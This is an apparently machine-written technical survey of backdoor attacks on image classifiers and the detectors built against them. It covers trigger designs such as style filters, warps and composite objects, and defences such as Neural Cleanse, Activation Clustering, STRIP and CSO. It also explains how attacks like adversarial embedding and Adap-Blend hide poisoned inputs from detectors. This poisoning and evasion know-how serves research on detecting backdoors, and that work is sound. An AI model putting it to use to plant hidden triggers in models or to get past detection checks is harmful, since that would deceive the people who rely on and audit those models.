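The evidence that detoxification succeeds is mostly indirect. In a VGG model trained on GTSRB, the number of compromised neurons fell with each round, especially in the early layers, and the number that the injector could exploit fell even faster. Cheng and colleagues also report that three scanners, ABS, Neural Cleanse and ULP, failed to detect the finished models, which suggests that the simplest shortcuts were gone.

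But the search can find only what the injector can produce, and the injector's design is slightly simpler than the sunset generator's. For the neuron counts, the researchers also trained the injector on one compromised neuron at a time, so they could have missed a shortcut that depended on several neurons together. If the search finds no shortcut in a model, the model may have learned the style, or it may have learned only a shortcut too complicated for the injector to produce.

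The success rates in the table come from models that had been poisoned but not yet detoxified, so they may measure how well the models responded to the purplish tint. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Cheng and colleagues plotted the rates during detoxification and saw only small fluctuations, so the backdoor evidently still worked in the later models. They did not plot this for VGG-Face or ImageNet, so the 99.0% on ImageNet applies only to the model before detoxification. The tests used 200 images per model, but some published rates, such as 97.8%, are not possible with exactly 200 images and may be averages.

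Designing a trigger as a high-level feature therefore does not ensure that the model learns that feature. The model is trained only on the images, so it learns some difference that separates the triggered ones from the others. In both WaNet and DFST, the attack success rate was high even before the researchers removed the shortcut, so a high success rate alone does not show what a model has learned. Testing for this requires images that contain the suspected shortcut without the full trigger.

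### Combinations of ordinary objects and scenes

The most abstract triggers consist of things the model has already learned to recognize. In the composite attack (Lin and colleagues, 2020), the trigger is a combination of two classes. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes a CIFAR-10 version in which a model classifies a mixture of an airplane and an automobile as a bird. Neither object activates the backdoor on its own. The attacker makes the training examples with a "mixer", a procedure that combines two pictures into one, and labels them "bird".

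Once the model is in use, an attacker might not need to edit an image, since a photograph could show both objects. But the training images come from a mixer, and if every mixed picture is labelled "bird", the model could learn another shortcut, which is to recognise the seam between two pictures and ignore what they show. To prevent this, an attacker could also mix pictures of the same class, such as two airplanes, and keep the correct label. The noise mode in WaNet serves the same purpose.

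A natural trigger can be a single object or a type of scene. In FREEEAGLE's example, the trigger is a green meadow, and the model classifies a sheep in the meadow as a wolf. The attacker needs training pictures that contain the object or scene and have the target label. They can find such pictures, take new ones or, as in VSSC, edit the object into existing pictures.

A model trained with such objects as triggers can learn to respond to something that often appears with them. If most of the dogs with harnesses in a training set stand on pavements, for example, the model might learn the pavement. Most photographs of real harnesses also activated VSSC's backdoors, so those models had learned something that was not limited to the edited pictures. The photographs that did not activate the backdoors may have lacked a detail the models relied on.

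### Why searches for a fixed pattern miss these triggers

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that work on all clean images:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|$$

The first term rewards patterns that make the classifier assign images to class $t$, and the second penalises large masks. This objective suits a patch trigger, which the formula can reproduce exactly.

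The formula cannot reproduce a warp, because it uses only the pixel's own value and a warp also depends on neighbouring pixels. In the earlier example, a warp turned a pixel of value 100 into 110 because its neighbour had the value 140. If the neighbour had been 60, the same warp would have given 90. A fixed mask and pattern would give the same result in both cases.

A mask and pattern could approximate some filters, those that calculate each new pixel value from the old one alone, but the mask would have to cover the whole picture, and the search penalises large masks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns recovered by Neural Cleanse succeeded on 63.63% of images for the 1977 filter, 67.46% for Kelvin and 73.93% for Moon, compared with 92.40% for a patch. Three other methods that search for fixed patterns had similar trouble with filters.

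A trigger search can be expected to have some success even when it has not found the real trigger. Cheng and colleagues point out that a large enough pattern can make a model assign images to any class, since it can cover the whole picture. A search for pixel patterns can also catch a feature-space attack, because its result depends on what the model learned, regardless of what the attacker intended. This happens if the model learned a pixel-level shortcut, as the early WaNet models did.

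### UNICORN's search over transformations

UNICORN, a method by Wang and colleagues, extends the search from patterns to transformations. It learns a mask, a pattern and the representation to which it applies them, so it can produce changes that depend on the picture, including warps and filters.

With so much freedom, the search could easily find a transformation that confuses the model but is unrelated to the backdoor. Wang and colleagues guard against this by testing the activations in the last convolutional layer. They look for a small part of the layer that the recovered trigger controls, then combine those activations from a triggered image with the remaining activations from a different, clean image. The trigger passes if the model still chooses the target class. An ordinary distortion might fail because it works by damaging information about the original object, and the clean image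 restores such information. A backdoor should pass because its signal overrides whatever else the picture shows.

The tests covered eight attacks and nine network designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the defender had ten clean images per class. The recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.60%. This average gives equal weight to the four "spaces" into which Wang and colleagues sort the attacks, although two contain only one attack each. Weighting the eight attacks equally gives about 96.0%. The average rates were 96.37% for the three pixel-space attacks, 96.55% for the three filters, 95.55% for WaNet and 93.92% for BppAttack. The lowest single result was 82.29%, for BppAttack on MobileNetV2.

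These figures measure how well the recovered triggers work on backdoored models, and are not detection rates. To detect a backdoor, a defender also needs to know how often the same search finds an effective transformation in a clean model, because a search that always finds one cannot distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

The eight attacks also leave out Refool, LIRA, DFST and composite triggers, and UNICORN's limits could matter for some of them. On GTSRB, Refool's mixed reflections had an average SSIM of 0.828, below UNICORN's default minimum of 0.85, so many of its triggered images would fall below that limit. UNICORN might still find a milder change that activates the same backdoor. With DFST before detoxification, for example, it might recover the purplish tint, which would be enough to reveal the backdoor but would give a poor idea of the attacker's trigger.

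## Separating triggered inputs by their latent representations

Methods that reconstruct a trigger examine a finished model. A filter can instead examine each image's latent representation, the activations just before the final layer. These filters assume that a backdoored model can assign the same label for different reasons. It labels a photograph of a dog "dog" because of the fur and ears, but gives a triggered photograph of a cat that label because of the trigger. The two images should therefore produce different activations.

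Suppose the latent representation has only two activations. The first rises with dog-like features and the second with the trigger, and the model classifies an image as a dog if their sum is above 8. Four photographs of dogs produce the activations (8, 1), (9, 2), (10, 1) and (9, 0). A clean photograph of a cat produces (2, 1), which adds up to 3. Adding the trigger to this photograph raises the second activation by 6, so it produces (2, 7) and the model classifies it as a dog. If a second triggered cat produces (4, 7), a plot of the six images classified as dogs shows the four real dogs in one corner and the two triggered cats in another.

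### Activation Clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) designed a method for finding such groups in a training set. The defender needs no images known to be clean. The defender trains the model on the whole suspect dataset, runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The next step is to sort the images by class and compress each class's activations into a few dimensions, because distances are less informative when there are very many dimensions.

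Next, the k-means algorithm divides each class into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, and moves each centre to the average of its images. It repeats the last two steps until no image changes cluster. In the example, the four dogs are nearer to the centre that starts at (9, 2), and the two cats are nearer to the one that starts at (4, 7). The centres then move to (9, 1) and (3, 7) and stay there.

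Since k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, the defender has to decide whether the division means anything. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the model without one cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. If most of them get the label they had in the dataset, the cluster is probably legitimate. Triggered cats would mostly come out as cats. This test is expensive, because it requires training another model.
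- **Relative size.** In the experiments, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while k-means put the triggered images in a separate cluster more than 99% of the time. A small cluster is therefore suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data.

The expected size of the suspicious cluster depends on the attack. When a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 has a poisoning rate of 5%, about a third of the images labelled with the target class contain the trigger. At a rate of 0.3%, only about 3% do.

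To calculate the silhouette score of an image, let $a$ be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole class is the average over its images. The triggered cat at (2, 7) is 2 units from the other triggered cat and on average 9.2 from the dogs, so its score is 0.78. The average for all six images is about 0.8. Without the cats, k-means would split the dogs into two pairs with a score of only 0.17.

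Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 if the defender has no clean data for calibration. The score for the four dogs would exceed it and raise a false alarm. Four points are too few to prove much, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a similar problem with real images. The researchers searched for triggers that work on unpoisoned models, then computed silhouette scores for sets of images with and without those triggers. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets had high scores. The premise may be weaker in this setting, because a trigger that works on a clean model has to use features the model already associates with the class.

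The original tests of Activation Clustering were also fairly easy. The triggers were inverted pixels in the corner of MNIST digits, a Post-it on stop signs and a fixed signature at the end of film reviews. None was designed to keep the activations of triggered inputs close to those of clean ones.

To check new images as well, a defender can save the two centres and reject any image that falls closer to the suspicious one.

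### Spectral Signatures

Spectral Signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, gives each image a score instead of dividing the class into clusters. The defender again trains a model on the suspect data and collects the latent representations of one class at a time. If $h_i$ is the representation of image $i$ and $\bar h$ is the class average, the score is

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

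where $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most. The score is high for images that lie far from the average in that direction.

In the example, the average of the six images is (7, 3), and they vary most along the diagonal that runs from the cats to the dogs. The triggered cats score about 41 and 24, and no dog scores more than 13. The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the model. With a limit of two, the defender would remove both cats and one dog.

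This works only if the trigger causes more variation than anything else in the class. When a share $p$ of the images lies at a distance $d$ from the rest, the gap adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. Suppose 3% of the images carry a trigger that moves them 8 units, in a direction where both groups otherwise have a variance of 1. The total variance in that direction is then about 2.9. If differences in the dogs' coat colour produce a variance of 100 in another direction, $v$ follows coat colour and the score mainly picks out unusually pale or dark dogs.

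### SPECTRE, SCAn and Beatrix

SPECTRE, from Hayase and colleagues (2021), corrects for this natural variation. It estimates the average and spread of the clean images using methods that a few outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the representations so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. The variance from coat colour falls from 100 to 1, while the variance in the trigger's direction stays at 2.9 and becomes the largest. SPECTRE also combines several directions in its score, in case the trigger's effect is spread across them.

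SCAn uses information from the other classes by treating each representation as a class average plus variation, such as pose or lighting, that follows the same pattern in every class. The defender estimates this pattern from clean images. SCAn then checks whether the representations in each class fit two groups with that variation much better than one, and treats the class as suspect if they do.

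The method was a response to source-specific attacks, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes these as stealthier than attacks whose trigger works on any image.

Beatrix, the method in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, checks which activations are high together. Suppose half the clean images of a class produce the activations (6, 0) and half produce (0, 6), while a triggered image produces (3, 3). The triggered image lies at the class average, so a filter that measures distance from the average would pass it. But the product of its two activations is 9, while the product for every clean image is 0. Beatrix calculates many such products, learns their normal range from clean images of each class, and flags an image whose products fall too far outside that range. It can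 check a single new image without clustering a whole dataset.

### How different the activations are

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) directly test the premise in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. For each of several attacks on CIFAR-10, they used clean images to find the activations that normally identify the target class. They then compared those activations in different groups of images with those in clean images of the target class. A similarity of 1 means the activations point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

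| Attack | Clean images of the target class | Triggered images | Clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Single pixel | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Label-consistent | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| WaNet | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BppAttack | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

With BadNets, triggered images resembled the target class even less than clean images of other classes did. As the premise predicts, the trigger produced the target label without making the images resemble the class. BppAttack's triggered images, by contrast, came close to the target class on the class's own features, which leaves a filter fewer differences to detect. These figures cover only the features natural to the class, however, so BppAttack may still produce a separate signal elsewhere in the representation.

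The size of a trigger does not determine how visible it is in the activations. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves triggered and clean representations poorly separated. Yang and colleagues also used one pixel, changed by 75 on a scale of 255, and found a clear difference (0.27 versus 0.71). The two accounts use different measures, so they may not contradict each other.

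### Attacks that merge the two groups

An attacker who runs the training can penalise the model whenever its triggered and clean representations differ. In the adversarial embedding attack of Tan and Shokri (2020), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of representation apart while the classifier learns to defeat it. In general terms, the classifier minimises

$$\ell_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{disc}}$$

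where $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is its error on clean and triggered images, $\ell_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the two-dimensional example, this would push the triggered cats from around (3, 7) towards the dogs at (9, 1). If they arrived there, neither clustering nor a spectral score could find them.

Wasserstein Backdoor, from Doan, Lao and Li (2021), trains a trigger generator and the classifier together. Instead of a discriminator, it uses the Wasserstein distance to keep clean and triggered representations close. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. DEFEAT (2022) also combines a barely visible perturbation, fitted to the model, with a constraint on the latent representations. All three attacks require the attacker to control training.

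Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who only supplies data can also weaken the separation. Their attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, put the trigger on some training images but keep the correct labels. The trigger alone no longer guarantees the target label, so training pushes the model less strongly to give it an overwhelming activation. The attacks also use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Adap-Blend, for example, blends only parts of its picture into each training image. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an average overall change ($L_2$) of 2.63 in its training images and 4.97 in its test images.

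### Separability and attack success

Tajalli and colleagues calculated silhouette scores for these attacks and several others, using ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They already knew which training images carried triggers, so the scores measure how far apart the clean and triggered groups were. A defender would still have to find the groups. The last column gives a second measure, DSWD, which compares the distributions of clean and triggered test images along the directions that best distinguish them. Higher values mean the distributions are further apart.

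| Attack | Silhouette, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned | Silhouette, 0.3% poisoned | ASR, 0.3% poisoned | DSWD, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFST | 0.519 | 100% | 0.339 | 100% | 2.63 |
| BadNets | 0.507 | 100% | 0.355 | 100% | 2.54 |
| Narcissus | 0.491 | 100% | −0.007 | 98.9% | 1.90 |
| Blend | 0.473 | 99.8% | 0.276 | 94.8% | 2.08 |
| WaNet | 0.382 | 98.5% | 0.378 (2% poisoned) | 95.3% (2% poisoned) | 1.62 (2% poisoned) |
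| Adap-Patch | 0.254 | 30.1% | 0.050 | 92.2% | 1.91 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.231 | 53.9% | 0.149 | 87.9% | 2.10 |

DFST's images were no harder to separate than those with a BadNets patch, so making a trigger more abstract does not by itself hide it in the activations. The two attacks' scores, 0.519 and 0.507, are too close to rank them, since scores for comparable attacks typically varied by about 3% between training runs.

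WaNet's score is lower partly because its triggered images form several small groups according to their original class, while the silhouette score is calculated as if they were one loose cluster. Tajalli and colleagues therefore also compared each group separately with the clean images of the target class. They added the spreads of the two groups and divided by the distance between their centres, so a higher value means more overlap. In the two-dimensional example, both spreads are 1 and the centres are 8.5 apart, which gives 0.24. At a poisoning rate of 5%, WaNet averaged 0.641 and DFST 0.650, so their triggered images overlapped with the target class by about the same amount.

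At the same poisoning rate, Adap-Patch seems much better hidden than BadNets, but it succeeded on only 30.1% of triggered images. A trigger that barely changes the activations will often fail to change the model's answer, so a low silhouette score may mean that the backdoor did not form properly. Similarly, when Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet with different random seeds, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two runs with weaker backdoors also left smaller traces in the model.

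Adap-Patch did much better at a poisoning rate of 0.3% than at 5%, possibly because the training set at 5% contained so many correctly labelled triggered images that the model learned to ignore the trigger. The result at 0.3% was consistent across 15 runs with three target classes, with silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20 and a success rate of at least 80% in 13 of the runs. The lowest silhouette score over 28 models with four other attacks was 0.37, but those models had a poisoning rate of 5%, which makes the comparison less fair.

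However, low separability and high success did not occur together as consistently on other datasets. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, Adap-Patch succeeded on less than 3% of triggered images on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. Adap-Blend was more reliable with 5% of the images poisoned, succeeding on 90.6% of triggered images on CIFAR-100 and 94.9% on Imagenette, with silhouette scores of just 0.038 and 0.063.

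But an ordinary blended picture can be equally hard to separate. On Imagenette at 5%, Blend had a silhouette score of 0.022, compared with 0.588 for BadNets, although its designers did not try to hide it in the latent representation. Blend succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images. The score also depends on the network. BadNets succeeded on 100% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with both ResNet18 and ViT-Small, a small transformer, but its silhouette score was 0.507 with ResNet18 and 0.263 with ViT-Small.

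The low scores also reflect the training set more than the images the attacker submits later, because Tajalli and colleagues computed the silhouette score from poisoned training images and DSWD from triggered test images. At 0.3%, Narcissus had a silhouette score of about zero, which makes sense because its poisoned training images are genuine members of the target class with a faint perturbation. At test time, the attacker puts a stronger trigger on images from other classes, and the DSWD was 1.90, not far below Blend's 2.08. Adap-Patch had a similar DSWD of 1.91. A defender who found nothing when clustering the training data might still detect these triggers at test time.

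The exact silhouette scores deserve some caution because they come from t-SNE, a method that compresses the 512 activations into a two-dimensional map without preserving distances. The CIFAR-10 maps and the original activations gave only moderately similar rankings of the attacks on a related measure, the overlap between groups (a correlation of 0.52). A large gap between scores, such as 0.05 versus 0.50, is therefore more informative than a precise ranking.

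### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

When triggered and natural features are hard to separate, a defender can try to suppress the natural ones. Yang and colleagues do this with Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), which inspects a trained model rather than individual images. It can therefore identify the attacker's target class but not which inputs carry the trigger.

CSO is an addition to existing detectors such as MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an artificial image that maximises the margin, the gap between the score for that class and the next highest score. A backdoor tends to make the target class's margin unusually large. But a class with very distinctive natural features can also have a large margin, which may cause a false alarm or hide the real target.

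A simplified example shows how CSO deals with this. Suppose the score for "dog" is $a_1+a_2$, where $a_1$ measures natural dog features and $a_2$ measures the trigger. The score for "frog", an easily recognised class without a backdoor, is $1.5a_3$. If the detector can choose any activation vector of length 1, the highest possible scores are 1.41 for dog and 1.5 for frog, so the wrong class looks more suspicious. If the detector can't use the natural features $a_1$ and $a_3$, the highest frog score falls to 0, but the dog score can still reach 1.

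Real networks do not divide their features so neatly. CSO therefore learns which activations matter to each class from a few clean images, ten per class in most of the experiments, and penalises the search for using them:

$$-\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t}g_k(z)\Big]+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

The detector looks for the image $z$ that minimises this quantity. The part in brackets is the margin of class $t$, $C_t(z)$ is the similarity between the activations of $z$ and the natural features of the class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

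Yang and colleagues tested each attack on ten backdoored models, five times per model, and counted a detection only if the method also identified the correct target class. They used poisoning rates close to the minimum at which each attack still worked, which made detection harder.

| CIFAR-10 attack | Poisoning rate | Detected by MMBD | Detected by MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
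| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| BppAttack | 1% | 0% | 36% |

With CSO, MMBD also correctly classified 96% of clean models, up from 86%. UNICORN, which searches over transformations, correctly classified only 52% in the same experiments, so it is not a reliable detector even though its reconstructed triggers have high success rates.

BppAttack was the hardest of these attacks for CSO to detect. This fits the similarity figures above, because CSO suppresses whatever the trigger shares with the target class, and BppAttack's triggered images were the closest to that class. Detection rose to 88% when the researchers increased the poisoning rate to 10%.

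They then tested attacks designed to remove the separation. MMBD with CSO detected Adap-Blend 98% of the time, although the attack had a success rate of 90.6%. For a harder test, they built a trigger from the target class's own features. The target class was "dog", and each poisoned image contained a random 8-by-8-pixel crop from a picture of a dog's face. Their blend ratio is the weight of the trigger, so a ratio of 0.8 means a transparency of 0.2.

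| Blend ratio | Transparency τ | Similarity of triggered images to dogs | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 88.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 98.8% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 100% | 90% |

At a ratio of 0.8, the triggered images were almost as similar to clean dogs as clean dogs were to each other (0.67), but CSO still detected the backdoor 90% of the time. To get this lower detection rate, the attacker had to make the trigger more visible, and the dog's face was easy to see in the pictures.

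Other attacks reduced detection much further. CSO detected only 40% of backdoors made with Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding, although MMBD alone detected none. With DRUPE, an attack that spreads triggered representations among the clean ones, detection was 60% with CSO and 4% without it. The dog-face attack put target-class features into the image but used ordinary training, whereas Tan and Shokri's attack changed the training to hide the difference between triggered and clean representations. CSO's good result on the dog face is therefore weak evidence that it would detect backdoors made by an attacker who controls the training.

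Even an attacker who only supplies data can make detection harder by including correctly labelled triggered images. Yang and colleagues tested this with a BadNets attack intended to work on one source class, adding triggered images from other classes with their true labels. When these images made up 0.1% of the training set, detection fell from 96% to 70% and the attack success rate stayed at 92%. At 0.3%, detection fell to 46% and the attack success rate was 89%.

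### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A model may respond to patterns the attacker never used in training. The final layer receives only the latent representation, so any change to the image that produces the right activations will produce the target label. In the two-dimensional example, any change that raises a cat's second activation from 1 to 7 works as a trigger.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* looked for such alternative triggers. For each backdoored model, the researchers computed a "backdoor direction" in the latent space by subtracting the average representation of clean images from that of triggered images. To check it, they moved the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction in a BadNets model. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered images, and to nearly 100% after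 the full distance.

They then altered clean images step by step to increase both the target class's probability and movement in the backdoor direction. With changes of at most 32 out of 255, these new triggers succeeded on 92% to 100% of images for four attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They next applied two repair methods, BAN and NAD, to the same kinds of model. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match the internal activity of a clean model.

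| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that most of these repairs had succeeded. The table therefore supports the paper's warning against that test. However, the paper's introduction claims that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence, and none of these figures is that high.

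It is less certain that the alternative triggers used what remained of the backdoor. The researchers calculated a separate change for each image, and such changes can often make even a clean model give a chosen answer. They tested the original triggers on clean models, where the success rate was close to chance, but did not report testing the alternative ones this way. An ordinary attack that ignored the backdoor direction also reached the target class on 98.2% of images with the BadNets model, using changes of at most 8. The success rates after repair may therefore partly reflect a general weakness of image classifiers. A single pattern that worked on many images in a repaired model, but not in a clean one, would be much stronger evidence.

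The paper argues that input filters cannot stop alternative triggers because the triggers' pixels differ from the original pattern, but it did not test any filters. The argument holds for a filter that looks for a known patch, but one that reads the latent representation might catch these triggers, since the search for them is designed to move the activations in the same direction as the original trigger does.

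## Filters that disturb the input and watch the prediction

A defender needs access to a model's internals to examine its latent representations. Someone who uses a classifier through an online service may receive only class probabilities, but can still alter a suspect image, submit the altered copies and compare the predictions.

An ordinary photograph of a cat contains many clues to its class, such as the ears, fur and outline, and most disturbances weaken all of them together. The prediction for a triggered photograph depends mainly on the trigger, so it may be unusually stable when a disturbance leaves the trigger intact and may change unusually easily when the trigger is damaged. These filters look for one or both of these signs.

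### STRIP

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for stability. It works in four steps:

1. Average the suspect image, pixel by pixel, with a clean image.
2. Give the mixture to the model and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat this with many other clean images. Pang and colleagues used 64.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, take the average and flag the suspect image if the result is below a threshold.

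Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, it is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

With ten classes, entropy is highest, at 3.32 bits, when the model gives each class a probability of 10%. If one class has 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. For a mixture of a clean cat image and a ship image, the model might give "cat" and "ship" 50% each, which is 1 bit. If the cat image carries a trigger for the class "dog", the model may give "dog" 99% whether the image is mixed with a ship, a truck or a frog.

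The defender can use clean images to set the threshold, for example at the entropy that only 5% of them fall below. However, entropy measures the model's confidence regardless of which class it chooses. If the ship stands out so strongly that the model is 99% sure of "ship", that mixture also has an entropy of 0.11, even though the model no longer predicts "cat". So a clean image passes only if the model is unsure about enough of its mixtures.

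Mixing also weakens the trigger. If $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the triggered one and $z$ the clean image mixed with it, the mixture is

$$\frac{x'+z}{2}=\frac{x+z}{2}+\frac{x'-x}{2}$$

Mixing the input equally with a second image halves the change that the trigger made. An opaque white patch raises a grey pixel of value 100 by 155, and about 78 of that remains in the mixture. At a transparency of 0.8, the patch raises the pixel by 31, and about 16 remains. The second image can contribute anything from 0 to 128 at the same pixel, so ordinary differences between pictures easily hide the faint trigger.

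Pang and colleagues describe this as doubling the trigger's transparency. More exactly, it halves the pattern's weight, so the transparency of an opaque trigger rises from 0 to 0.5, and a transparency of 0.8 rises to 0.9.

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives when the input is mixed with another image, that it outweighs everything else in the mixture, and that it works on any image. A faint trigger may not survive. A warp survives only in part, because the model learned to respond to fully warped images and the mixture combines a warped image with an unwarped one. Noise calculated for a single image, as in LIRA, may not work on the mixture, which is in effect a new image. A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes, so it can also fail on a mixture.

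### STRIP on different triggers

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP on many kinds of trigger at a poisoning rate of 5% in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. They report the AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five network designs.

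| Attack | Trigger | STRIP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 97.66% |
| Label-consistent | Patch with calculated noise | 96.04% |
| Dynamic | A few pixels, computed for each image | 89.75% |
| WaNet | Warp | 84.64% |
| Blend | Blended cartoon | 83.02% |
| DFST | Sunset style | 58.51% |
| SIG | Stripes | 57.44% |
| Nashville | Photo filter | 48.30% |

STRIP did little better than guessing on the sunset style and slightly worse than guessing on the Nashville filter. Both triggers change the whole picture, and a person can easily see a photo filter. STRIP can still miss such a visible trigger because averaging a tinted picture with an ordinary one halves the tint and adds colours from a scene that never had it.

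The results for Dynamic and WaNet are better than the three assumptions would suggest, probably because of how Huang and colleagues trained the models. They assumed an attacker who can only poison data, so they used the triggers from these attacks but not the special training procedures. Without those procedures, the model did not have to learn to reject a pattern made for another image. They also had to strengthen the warp, because the original settings did not produce an effective attack through poisoning alone. Without WaNet's noise mode, the model could rely on softened texture instead of the warp. STRIP's 84.64% may therefore not apply to WaNet as originally designed.

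STRIP's performance also depends on the dataset. With a patch trigger, it scored 95.84% on a subset of ImageNet but only 59.59% on German traffic signs. On the ImageNet subset, its score fell to 68.73% against SSBA, which uses faint perturbations.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) made a second comparison, with fainter triggers, in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*. They reproduced STRIP and tested it on three datasets. It flagged 63.40% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) at a trigger intensity of 0.15, 73.95% on German traffic signs at 0.2, and 96.32% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5. Detection rose with trigger strength, as the halving argument predicts, but the evidence is weak because each intensity was tested on a different dataset and network. On Fashion-MNIST, STRIP also flagged 32.60% of the clean images,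 which suggests that it would have struggled there with any trigger.

### Covering or moving part of the image

NEO covers one part of the image after another with a small block and checks whether the model's prediction changes. If covering one spot changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", that spot may have held the trigger, and NEO can use the covered image to recover the correct label.

Transparency matters less for NEO than for STRIP. NEO's block hides everything under it, so a faint patch that still activates the backdoor is as easy to detect as an opaque one. The trigger must fit under the block, so NEO doesn't work on blended pictures, warps or filters that cover the whole image. It can also raise a false alarm when the classification of a clean image depends on a small detail, such as the one digit that distinguishes two speed-limit signs.

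The search is slow. A 3-by-3 block has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image and more than 49,000 in a 224-by-224 image. Pang and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per image for NEO, about 40 times as long as for STRIP.

SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an attribution method to score each pixel by its contribution to the model's answer. It cuts out the highest-scoring region and pastes it onto clean images. If most of these then get the same label as the suspect image, the region may be a trigger. A pasted region could also change the answer just by hiding the object beneath it, so SentiNet repeats the test with a meaningless pattern of the same shape.

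The method suits patch triggers, which work wherever the attacker puts them. A cat's face in a street scene is less likely to determine the prediction, although a large one might. The method is less suited to warps, which have no region that a defender could cut out, and to perturbations computed for one image, which may have no effect on another.

Some evidence suggests that attribution can reveal a trigger. Pang and colleagues compared the attribution maps of 100 clean images with those of the same images carrying an opaque trigger. For the target class, the two sets of maps differed by 8.52% in a backdoored model and by 0.12% in a clean one. Pang and colleagues also warn that an attacker might adapt the backdoor to produce misleading maps.

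Checking that an attribution map points to the right pixels is harder. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors for this test because the location of the trigger is known. The benchmark replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest in a triggered image with the same pixels from the clean original. If the method has found the trigger, this should disable the backdoor and restore the model's original answer. The benchmark also varies the trigger's visibility, defined as the weight of the pattern, $1-\tau$.

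With a blended trigger at $\tau=0.5$, ignoring the signs of the scores noticeably changed the highlighted regions, especially in small images. A filter like SentiNet could therefore cut out a different part of the same picture because of a processing choice unrelated to the trigger.

### Scaling and corrupting

SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies every pixel value by two, three and so on, capping the results at 255. It flags an image if the model gives most of the brightened copies the same label as the original. The premise is that brightening eventually destroys natural features, such as fur, but leaves the trigger effective.

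The effect of scaling on a faint trigger depends on the background. A white pattern at a transparency of 0.8 raises a dark pixel from 40 to 83, a difference of 43. Tripling both values gives 120 and 249, a difference of 129, so scaling strengthens the trigger, whereas STRIP would weaken it. But the same pattern raises a bright pixel only from 200 to 211, and doubling takes both values to the maximum of 255, so the trigger disappears.

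Warps should also survive scaling better than they survive mixing. Brightening a warped image gives the same result as warping a brightened one, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum value. Therefore, the trigger most likely to escape SCALE-UP is one that depends on small differences in bright parts of the image.

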